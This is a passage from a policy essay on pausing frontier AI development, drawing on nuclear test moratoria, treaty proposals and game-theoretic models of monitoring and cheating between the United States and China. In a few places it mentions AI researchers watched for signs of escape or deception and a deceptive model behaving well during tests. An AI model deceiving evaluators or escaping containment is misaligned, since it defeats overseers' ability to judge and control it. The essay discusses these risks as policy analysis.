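The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests in March 1958, just after finishing a series. The United States and Britain kept testing, so the Soviet Union resumed in the autumn. All three countries then stopped in early November, soon after talks on a test ban began, without a treaty or inspections. In September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly resumed and conducted more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States restarted underground tests within weeks but needed until April 1962 to begin a major series in the atmosphere.

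This is the closest case to an AI pause, because both countries stopped something they considered important to their rivalry. Both rushed to test before the halt, as AI companies might rush to finish large training runs before a pause. The country that had secretly prepared to resume gained a head start of several months. A few months could matter more in AI, where the American lead is probably less than a year.

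President Kennedy made a more modest move on June 10, 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev responded well, and on August 5 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The speech may have hastened an agreement that both leaders already wanted after the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy gave up little, since the United States had just completed a large series of tests and could continue testing underground.

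The AI equivalent would be to give up one especially dangerous activity and carry on with the rest. The 1963 treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but didn't stop either country from developing new warheads. A limit on AI that allowed as much other work to continue could reduce one danger without slowing the contest much. It would also be harder to verify. Other countries could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are computing.

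President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpile. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Russia admitted this only in 1992. Nixon's decision still made sense for the United States, because nuclear weapons already deterred an attack and military planners saw little use for biological ones.

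That reasoning would not apply to frontier AI, which both countries consider extremely valuable. If China secretly kept developing it during an American halt, the United States might have no other technology to make up for the loss. But a large AI programme is probably harder to hide than a biological weapons programme, because it needs big data centres and a lot of electricity, while a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant.

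A country that slows down first may find that its rival doesn't want to follow, as happened when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. He extended the halt several times, but the Reagan administration refused to match it, saying that it still needed tests and that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of its own. The United States conducted more than 20 tests before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The halt did allow American scientists to set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site, which helped show that outsiders could monitor a ban. A Chinese pause on AI might end the same way, because the American government could welcome the pause and still continue its own AI development.

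The 1991 initiatives were the fastest success. On September 27, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and foreign bases and destroy many of them. Gorbachev announced similar cuts on October 5, and together they covered many thousands of weapons. No treaty required the cuts, and neither country could inspect the other's. American officials later complained that Russia had not completed its part.

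Bush acted quickly because the Soviet Union was breaking up and might lose control of its weapons. Both governments feared an accident or theft involving those weapons, as well as an attack by the other. The danger of losing control of AI could likewise give the United States and China a common interest. But the weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union gave up in 1991 were old and no longer much needed. Neither country stopped developing a technology that it expected to decide the contest between them.

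In the three cases where the first mover gave up something it could easily spare, the rival at least signed a matching commitment or announced similar cuts. Both halts to all nuclear tests ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, but they make a small first move on AI look more promising than a long halt.

The United States could also begin by sharing safety methods. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. No country wants its rival to lose control of very capable AI, so a method for controlling such systems would be worth sharing. China could use it without promising anything in return. In Gan's simulations, when both programmes run to completion, such sharing can halve the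 risk that remains after a one-sided pause.

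## Designs for conditional and treaty-linked pauses

A country that doesn't want to slow down first can promise to stop when AI becomes too dangerous, or when its rival stops too. A treaty can combine both promises. The designers of such a pause must decide what triggers it, who judges whether the trigger has been met, which countries must join before the rules bind anyone, what the rules forbid, and how they end.

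A bad choice on any of these can make the pause useless. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, takes effect only once 44 named countries have ratified it. Several, including the United States and China, never have, so the treaty still isn't in force 30 years later.

### Four proposals

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, has proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would let AI development continue until government experts judged a model too dangerous (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). Government institutes that test AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute, would set a compute threshold. Developers that crossed it would have to let the institutes test their models at intervals during training. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, such as possible loss of human control over a model, the governments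 in the treaty would have to make sure that the model's development stopped.

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, would ban all training runs above 10^24 operations without requiring such a finding. That limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models but couldn't train them further with more than 10^23 operations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored data centre. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to complete a run of 10^24 operations.

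The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* introduces Plan A, a year-by-year scenario meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes its main steps in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In the late 2020s, the United States and China agree to move almost all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. From the early 2030s, they allow AI to advance up to a shared ceiling, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s, they pause when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and they don't allow superintelligence until about 2040. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year even during the pause.

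PauseAI (2024) wants to stop the training of general AI more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 until developers can guarantee its safety. An agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear programmes would have to approve large training runs and new releases. PauseAI says individual countries, especially the United States, should start the pause at once. But it accepts that no country will risk its competitive advantage for long unless others pause too, so it also wants a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations.

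| | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | MIRI's draft | Plan A | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What starts the pause** | A finding that a model's risk is unacceptable | The agreement itself | AI reaches the level of top human experts | The treaty itself |
| **Who decides** | Public safety institutes | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | The United States and China together | A new international agency |
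| **Who must join** | At least the United States and China | The United States and China first, then as many others as possible | The United States and China first, then others with major AI programmes or chip suppliers | All UN members |
| **What it limits** | Further development of the dangerous model | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | AI capability, under a shared ceiling | Training of general AI beyond GPT-4 |
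| **How it ends** | The institutes are satisfied that the risk is acceptable | No fixed date, and possibly after decades | About 2040, or later if AI still isn't safe | When safety and democratic control are assured, which may be never |

All four proposals need both the United States and China, but the two countries could start without everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next country would probably need a couple of years to reach the frontier. Scholefield and colleagues think trade and a share of AI's benefits are the most promising incentives for other countries to join. They cite a proposal under which members would restrict trade in AI products with countries that didn't meet common standards.

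### How capable AI should become before it stops

The AI Futures Project wants very capable AI before the pause because it expects to need the AI's help with safety research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that human researchers without AI help probably couldn't make superintelligence safe even in a decade. But he thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast as people, might do it in a few years. Under Plan A, these AI researchers would work in sealed data centres while humans and other AI systems watched for signs of escape or deception.

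Scher and colleagues call relying on AI for this research an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may not be able to solve the problem and more capable ones may themselves be unsafe. They also want the halt to come before anyone trains a dangerous model, because once one exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how developers train new ones. Kokotajlo considers Plan A better than the alternatives, though he puts the chance of a total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if countries adopt it.

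According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project expects a complete, permanent pause to collapse within years or decades, and thinks it would give secret projects more time to succeed. Astral Codex Ten cites the nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years, as an example of how short-lived such agreements can be. It also reports the project's estimate that a country hiding 1.5% of its computing power would need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage from it. If that is right, the risk of hidden computing power is a serious argument against a 30-year pause but a weak one against a five-year pause.

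Better training methods would also weaken a fixed compute cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run at MIRI's limit five years from now would be as effective as one about 240 times larger today. They would therefore restrict research into better methods, probably the hardest part of their proposal for a country that values scientific freedom to accept. Members could also lower the cap, but either the United States or China could veto the change.

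### Promises that companies can make

Companies could agree on a conditional pause without a treaty. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) suggested that a developer stop certain work whenever its model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would then hear about the danger, pause similar work and resume only once they had adequate safeguards. No such agreement was in place when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in the summer of 2026.

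The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" that July asked for the tools to set AI's pace deliberately, not for a stop, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Fortune (2026) reported that these tools would include ways to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. OpenAI responded that AI might one day advance so fast that the world would have to pace it.

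The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argued that companies and governments must prepare now because they won't be able to coordinate in time if they wait for an emergency. The Institute for Progress made a similar case and recommended that the United States and China write joint guidelines and prepare ways to check compliance. Such preparation doesn't require either country to give up its lead, but it also doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. The signatories of the employees' letter didn't specify how a slowdown would work.

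Admitting outside evaluators was the least demanding of Amodei's three steps and the only one that needed nobody else's agreement. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei about the need to pace development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, the news agency ANI reported. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat. There was still no agreement on the steps that would slow development.

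Anthropic's safety policy uses a different condition, based on its lead over competitors. Semafor reported that under the version adopted in February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. This protects Anthropic from falling behind, but it would work badly as a rule for the whole industry. At most one company can be well ahead of all the others, so if every company adopted this condition, at most one would pause, and in a close race none would. By contrast, every company could keep a promise to pause if the others paused, provided that each could check what the others were doing.

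### A national law that waits for a rival

A legislature could also commit in advance to a limit that takes effect only if a rival adopts an equivalent one. For example, Congress could ban training runs above 10^27 operations, starting 90 days after the president certifies that China has adopted an equivalent ban.

Such a law could change what China gains by holding out. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, restraint by either country added 3 units of safety to each country's result and subtracted 5 units from the result of the country that showed it. The table gives China's result in each case.

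| American law | China doesn't adopt a ban | China adopts a ban |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban takes effect immediately** | +3 | +1 |
| **Ban takes effect only if China adopts one** | 0 | +1 |

China does better by continuing if the United States stops unconditionally. But if the American ban takes effect only if China adopts one too, China does better by adopting it, and the United States loses nothing if China refuses. This assumes that both countries have these preferences and that neither cheats.

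If American law waited for a Chinese ban to take effect, and Chinese law waited for an American one, neither ban would start. Each law should therefore require only that the rival has passed an equivalent law, and both bans should then start on the same day. Congress would also have to define "equivalent". At a minimum, the Chinese ban should use the same method of counting computation and cover military and other state programmes.

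A president who opposed the ban could refuse to certify China's law, and one who supported it could certify a law that was too weak. Congress could reduce both risks by requiring a public report from technical experts and a decision within a fixed time. It could also require companies to start reporting large data centres and training runs immediately, so that officials would have the records they needed when the ban began. This reporting requirement would be an ordinary safety minimum, useful even if China never responded.

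The California, New York and Illinois laws contain no clause like this, and no prominent AI bill in Congress is known to have one. An obscure example may exist, because American legislators introduce hundreds of AI bills a year.

Climate policy offers a precedent. In 2007, EU leaders promised to cut greenhouse-gas emissions by 20% by 2020 whatever other countries did, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable cuts. The EU met the unconditional target but never adopted the higher one. A conditional offer can easily go unused, especially if the condition is vague or several countries have to meet it.

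Kokotajlo now prefers the reverse order, in which the United States regulates its own companies first and then invites China to match it, because he thinks slower American progress would also slow China's. This would reduce some of the danger while the United States waited for an answer, and it might make the invitation more credible. But the plan depends on how much Chinese labs copy from American ones, which nobody has measured well. The United States could limit that risk by following the European example and setting a mild limit at home, then a stricter one if China agreed.

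### How a pause would end

Negotiators have little experience in deciding when a treaty has succeeded and can end. Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none states criteria for ending the agreement entirely. Some expire on a set date. Most of their exit terms cover countries that want to leave before the agreement has achieved its purpose.

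This gap matters more for AI, because a pause could delay new medicines and much economic growth. A country may refuse to join if it can't see a way out of the pause. Finke therefore suggests raising the compute cap in stages and compares several conditions for doing so. An accurate condition tracks whether AI has become safer to develop.

| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Respect for national sovereignty | Precedent |
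|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No harmful AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Countries have created a joint AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and other preparations have advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed end date for a pause is easy to check, but reaching it is not evidence of safety, and companies could spend the pause preparing to race when it ends. A record without incidents is only weak evidence of safety, since AI that is harmless under restrictions may not be harmless without them. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also cause an incident on purpose. Progress in safety is the best test of whether development can resume, but experts don't agree on what would count as enough.

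Finke would postpone that question. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Postponing the question might help countries sign sooner, but a country that wanted to resume racing could reject every proposal until the agreement expired.

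A member could also leave early in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that suddenly obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. Construction can take as little as four months, so members with a longer notice period might still be bound by the cap when the outsider was ready to train. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in an earlier study.

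The same short notice would help a member that wanted to leave and race, because the others would have only four months to respond. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Without that clause, a country that felt trapped might break the agreement instead of leaving it openly.

If a pause collapses after several years, the race that follows could be much faster than the one it interrupted. Kokotajlo expects companies to keep building data centres during the pause, so they might restart with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. Gan's equations suggest that AI development that would have taken 18 months before the pause would then take about eight months with 10 times the computing power, or about three months with 100 times. If computing power doubled every six months throughout a five-year pause, the same work would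 take about one month.

If the deal broke down, Plan A would reduce this danger by destroying the data centres built since the deal began, which would return both countries roughly to where they started. But a government that was leaving in order to race would have a strong reason to keep its new data centres. A limit on how many chips countries build during the pause would be more reliable, though it would leave less computing power for medicine, business and safety research.

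### Disputes over the trigger

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty depends on judging how dangerous a model is, which experts can't yet do well. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in a test's wording can greatly alter a model's results, and that the UK institute says its tests can't certify a model as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that does well isn't necessarily dangerous. A model might answer questions about viruses without being able to help a novice make one.

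A dispute would be especially likely if the institutes disagreed. The public institute in a developer's own country may be the only one with enough access to test the developer's most sensitive models, so the United States might have to accept a Chinese institute's verdict on a Chinese model, even though that institute would answer to a government with an interest in the result.

Scholefield and colleagues respond that the institutes could make developers prove that the risk is below a set level. They cite American nuclear regulators, who aim to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. The AI Futures Project would allow each company a 1% risk each month, which over a year is more than a thousand times as high. Even people who favour strict rules therefore disagree widely about what level of risk would justify a pause.

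Righetti would look for evidence that could persuade politicians, such as a clear result from a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Nobody has an equally convincing test for loss of control, because a deceptive model might behave well during the test.

MIRI avoids most of this argument by basing its limits on something officials can count. But Scher and colleagues describe their thresholds as guesses, and the limits in other proposals for international rules range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Negotiators would still argue over where to set the limits, though before the agreement began rather than during a crisis.

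### The danger of waiting too long

A pause that starts only when AI is dangerous could start too late. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If progress then speeds up sharply, a treaty organisation that needs six months to test a model and settle a dispute might reach its decision after developers have built a much more capable model. Scher and colleagues want to stop now, both for this reason and because more chips and secret data centres will make a later agreement harder to enforce.

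Scholefield and colleagues propose testing models during training rather than after it, which would help if the institutes could recognise the danger in time. They also argue that governments can begin the groundwork now by auditing developers and requiring cloud companies to report who uses large amounts of computing power. A conditional treaty places a much smaller burden on countries today than MIRI's cap, so it may be easier to agree on before a crisis.

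Scholefield and colleagues recognise that governments may still act only after AI has caused visible harm. They recommend incident reports partly because these could build public support for stronger measures. MIRI accepts that the full agreement it proposes is politically impossible for now and suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building. Both groups therefore rely on safety minimums to prepare for a pause, though they disagree about how soon it should start.

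### Whether China would want a pause

Bessent gave the most common objection on September 8, 2026, when he said the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Beijing has shown little public interest in slowing down.

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that China would have good reasons to accept Plan A. China shares many American worries about AI, and because it is behind, it would do better under an agreement that let both countries reach the same ceiling than by losing the race. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) adds that an out-of-control AI system could threaten the Communist Party's rule. The think tank suspects that Beijing worries more about a reckless American lab than about its own companies, which it believes it can control.

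A post by the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) gives this argument some support. Many observers read the post as a list of Chinese conditions for talks. In it, CCTV said the two countries should distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and that American rules must apply equally to American companies. It also asked for outside audits of firms such as Anthropic.

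The Center for American Progress would use the distinction to define a shared trigger, starting with a narrow list of dangers that would require both countries to slow down. It considers CCTV's other condition mostly met, because the United States has already restricted some American models and Illinois will require audits. This seems too optimistic, since the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028 and the federal government still hasn't published the framework it uses to decide which models companies may release.

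The features that could attract China may also put off the United States. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead, and Kokotajlo wants other countries and companies to catch up during Plan A. Trump has said that he won't accept rules that put the United States behind China, and he might see a tie as a step toward that. The AI Futures Project estimates a 5% to 20% chance that something like Plan A will happen.

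## What keeps each side to a mutual pause

Suppose the United States and China each promised to pause for as long as the other did. Each would still gain most by advancing in secret while its rival waited, because it could win a large advantage before the rival noticed. A mutual pause therefore needs a way to catch cheating in time, and both countries must think the benefits of that method outweigh its drawbacks.

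### The agreement as a game

Gan models the problem as a game between two governments at a review date during a 36-month pause. Each government values survival at 1 and control over what advanced AI makes possible at 4. If both pause or both advance, each expects half of that control. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

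If both countries pause, each has a 90% chance of getting 3 units of value (1 for survival and 2 for half of the control), which comes to 2.5 after subtracting a cost of 0.2. If one country advances and its rival doesn't respond, the country that advances has an 80% chance of getting all 5 units, which comes to 3.2 after subtracting a cost of 0.8. The table gives one country's result in each case.

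| | Its rival pauses | Its rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **It advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and get 1.0 although both would prefer the 2.5 of a pause.

Monitoring can change this if it reveals a breakout within the response window. The other country then restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets the open-race payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is believable with these payoffs, because a country that kept waiting would get only 0.6.

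If p is the chance of catching a breakout in time, cheating is worth

3.2 · (1 − p) + 1.0 · p

The expected payoff from cheating is no higher than the 2.5 from complying once p, the chance of being caught, reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. This low chance is enough because, compared with complying, a cheater gains 0.7 if undetected and loses 1.5 if caught.

But if a government tried a breakout anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. Deterrence therefore fails if one government values control more than its rival thinks, or believes it can fool the inspectors. Reducing that chance to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which would cost over three times what either country gains from the agreement.

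Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of discoveries per month while a country is cheating. The chance of a discovery within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so m must be at least 0.383/w for a 32% chance. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, so m must be at least 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout.

Monitoring costs each country 27m, or 0.86 at the start. That reduces the value of the agreement from 2.5 to 1.64, which still beats a race. Neither country would pay more than 1.5, the difference between pausing and racing, and this limits m to 0.056. Monitoring can be both strong enough and cheap enough only if

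0.383 / w ≤ 0.056

The window must therefore be at least 6.9 months long.

### Why the window shrinks

Companies keep installing chips during the pause, and in Gan's scenario total compute still doubles every six months. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but the later a secret programme starts, the more compute it has and the faster it closes the gap.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost | Better than a race? |
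|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. Enough monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but neither country would pay for that much monitoring.

A fixed standard for inspectors would fail for the same reason. A requirement to detect any breakout within a year would be just fast enough at the start. But a breakout that began at month 12 would succeed in 8.6 months, so inspectors who found it after ten months would meet the standard and still be too late.

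Gan also varies the terms of the example.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

At half the cost, the agreement can hold for almost the whole pause. By month 31.8, only about four months remain, too few for a new breakout to succeed before the scheduled restart. Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer. Gan assumes it cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 6.8%, which gives each country more to lose by cheating and more reason to pay for monitoring.

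A limit on new chips would also help, because growing compute shrinks the window. Without that limit, a five-year pause like the one in Plan A would need far cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes in the example.

### How far the dates depend on the payoffs

As long as compute grows while capabilities stay frozen, the follower's catch-up time shrinks, whatever the two governments want. But the 32% and the month in which cooperation ends depend on payoffs Gan chose, and he says there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and control. The monitoring cost of 27 is also an assumption.

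The payoffs assume a much safer race than Gan's main scenario, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that discovered a breakout early in the pause would rather keep waiting than race. Its threat to restart wouldn't be believable, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. By month 6.1, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to work, and the agreement can hold until month 10.4.

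If full-speed development by the leader carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat to restart is believable from the first day, but the countries gain so little from pausing that they would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold for 5.3 months.

The initial 12-month window is another input to Gan's simulation, and the compute figures discussed earlier suggest that about eight months may be more realistic. With a 7.6-month window, the simulated agreement lasts only until month 2.5.

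Gan also treats any overtaking as decisive, even though in the scenario a leader overtaken during a 36-month pause still finishes first. If a temporary lead gave the follower no lasting advantage, it would have much less reason to cheat.

### What a narrower lead changes

Goldstein and Salib argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025) that the United States should race less if China catches up. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the other starts ten miles from it, should probably run. If both start at the same line, they should agree to cancel the race.

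For example, suppose a country values dominance at 100, sharing power at 70 and domination by its rival at 0. It prefers to race if it has a 90% chance of winning, which gives the race a value of 90, but prefers to share power if its chance is 50%, which lowers that value to 50. A narrower lead should therefore make an agreement more attractive to the United States.

Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that AI progress may speed up further progress, so that each step ahead is worth more than the one before. They reply that extra effort gains least when the countries are nearly tied, partly because the rival can match it. That reply seems weak if a small early advantage can grow, because a little extra effort at the start could then decide the race. They also accept that two evenly matched runners should run as hard as they can if they can't cancel the race. Their argument therefore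 depends on an agreement that both countries can trust.

Gan's results suggest that an agreement to pause is harder to sustain between equals. In the table, the American lead stays at six months while China gets closer in compute and makes more of its progress through its own research and less by copying.

| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Response window at the start | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
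|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| None, with half the leader's compute | 6.0 months | It never starts |
| None, with as much compute as the leader | 4.4 months | It never starts |

If the follower has as much compute as the leader, deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. An agreement between the two could start if monitoring cost half as much, but it would last only about five months by Gan's formula.

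If the two countries also had equally capable models, any secret advance would put the cheater ahead at once. The result would then depend on how large a lead the cheater needed to keep its rival from recovering. If six months of progress were enough, no agreement could start at the baseline cost, but if the cheater needed 12 months, the agreement could hold until month 12.4.

A smaller American lead would make the United States more willing to sign a mutual pause, but give it less time to respond if China cheated. Waiting for parity before signing would therefore be a mistake unless monitoring became much cheaper in the meantime.

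Gan's own payoffs don't support the claim that a leader becomes more willing to pause as its lead narrows. Gan assumes that a pause preserves the share of control each country would win in a race, so a strong leader gives up nothing by agreeing. That assumption suits a pause that freezes the American lead. Goldstein and Salib assume that the leader gives up a good chance of dominance, which suits a deal that lets China catch up.

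A pause that favours the leader is also harder to sustain. If the pause would give the leader 60% of the control instead of half, the follower has less to lose from a race and more to gain from a breakout. The agreement then lasts only until month 2.9.

Goldstein and Salib recognise that each country would worry that the other was racing in secret. They propose a joint laboratory, with one American and one Chinese chief executive, that would build the world's best models and share them with both countries. Governments would then need to know only that nobody else had a better model, and would not have to check every project. But governments would still have to detect a secret project that was overtaking the joint laboratory, which is the breakout that matters most in Gan's game.

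### When inspection is itself a danger

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), most technical methods for checking an AI agreement still need years of research, but inspectors with physical access to data centres could often do without such methods.

Giving inspectors access may be harder than paying for it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspectors who see enough to confirm that a country is complying may also learn how to attack it. If inspectors need to see more than the country can safely show, no deal is possible, even if both countries would be better off with one.

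Coe and Vaynman's starkest example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. They write that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow it. Without those inspections, Iraq couldn't convince other countries that it had stopped, which contributed to the American invasion in 2003.

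Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain feared that inspectors would expose its own military weaknesses. The most successful agreements of the period limited large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

Coe and Vaynman treat the financial cost of monitoring as negligible compared with the costs of arms and war. In their model, if inspection revealed only whether a country was complying, two countries could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The countries could inspect closely enough to detect cheating at once, which would leave the victim no worse off than without a deal.

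In Gan's game, by contrast, inspectors reveal no secrets, and the agreement ends because monitoring becomes too expensive. Coe and Vaynman are probably closer to the truth about the financial cost of monitoring. In Gan's example, each country spends more than half of its gain from the agreement on monitoring from the first day, which seems high for inspecting data centres that cost billions of dollars to build. If the real cost is much lower, the agreement could last far longer than 18.9 months, provided that both governments let the inspectors in.

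Each side would have good reasons to hesitate before admitting the other's inspectors. Chinese inspectors who checked what an American company was training might learn its methods or find weaknesses in its security. That would help China catch up and shorten the window that the inspections were supposed to protect. By Gan's formula for small changes, if inspections made China 10% faster at learning from American labs, a 12-month window would shrink by about 0.6 months. American inspectors might learn how to sabotage a Chinese data centre.

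How much access inspectors need depends on what the agreement limits. They can count chips without reading a company's code, but checking what those chips are training may require a closer look. A limit on chips would therefore expose fewer secrets than a limit on research, and the response window would also shrink more slowly. However, it would restrict ordinary uses of AI too. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this dilemma for technologies with both military and civilian uses.

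### Treaties that enforce themselves

No world government can force the United States or China to keep a promise. The economist Scott Barrett therefore argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning each country must find it worthwhile to join and to comply.

A World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute shows how the threat of retaliation can keep a country to an agreement. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and WTO judges found that they broke the rules. Barrett (2008) recounts in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the EU prepared its own tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state in the next presidential election. President George W. Bush removed the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

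The threat worked because the EU had good reason to carry it out. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) sets a stricter test, that the countries punishing a cheater must also not want to forgive it and renegotiate. The threat in Gan's game might fail that test. If the United States caught China in a breakout, each would get 1.0 from racing but 2.5 from going back to the pause. A Chinese government that expected forgiveness would have little to fear from discovery. Gan avoids this problem by assuming that a country can't stop a secret programme once it has begun.

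In Barrett's solution, the cheater must accept a punishment before cooperation resumes. An AI treaty could require a country caught in a breakout to stay paused while its rival advanced for a fixed number of months. If only two countries were involved, the rival would willingly carry out this punishment, because in Gan's payoffs it does better by advancing alone than by pausing. But the punishment would speed up a dangerous technology. Making the cheater surrender some of its chips would be safer, if the cheater would agree.

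Punishing a cheater becomes harder as more countries join a treaty, because countries that abandon the treaty to punish the cheater also hurt one another. Barrett finds that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, though the limit may be below three for one problem and 200 or more for another. An AI pause that begins with just the United States and China therefore has an advantage over a climate treaty, which needs many countries from the start.

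Other countries would have to join as they approached the frontier, and trade can help persuade them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, banned members from trading the harmful chemicals with outsiders. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that outsiders had fewer places to sell those chemicals as more countries joined. Rich members also helped poorer ones pay for the change. The trade restrictions and shared benefits proposed for an AI treaty would work similarly, but they would put less pressure on the United States or China because each has a large home market and its own chip companies.

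Two European climate offers made without such incentives had already failed before the unused offer of 2007. In 1992 the European Community offered to adopt a carbon and energy tax if the other rich countries did the same. They refused, and the Community dropped the tax. Before the Kyoto climate conference in 1997, Europe offered to cut emissions by 15% if the same countries matched it, but eventually settled for 8%.

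Barrett concludes that a climate treaty must get countries to join, make them comply, and require substantial cuts, all at once. Canada joined the Kyoto Protocol, but by 2005 its emissions were 30% above its target. The earlier United Nations climate convention had nearly every country as a member and perfect compliance, because it didn't require anyone to cut emissions. The United States and China could similarly sign a compute cap set above any training run that their companies were planning. Neither would have a reason to cheat, but the cap wouldn't slow anyone down.
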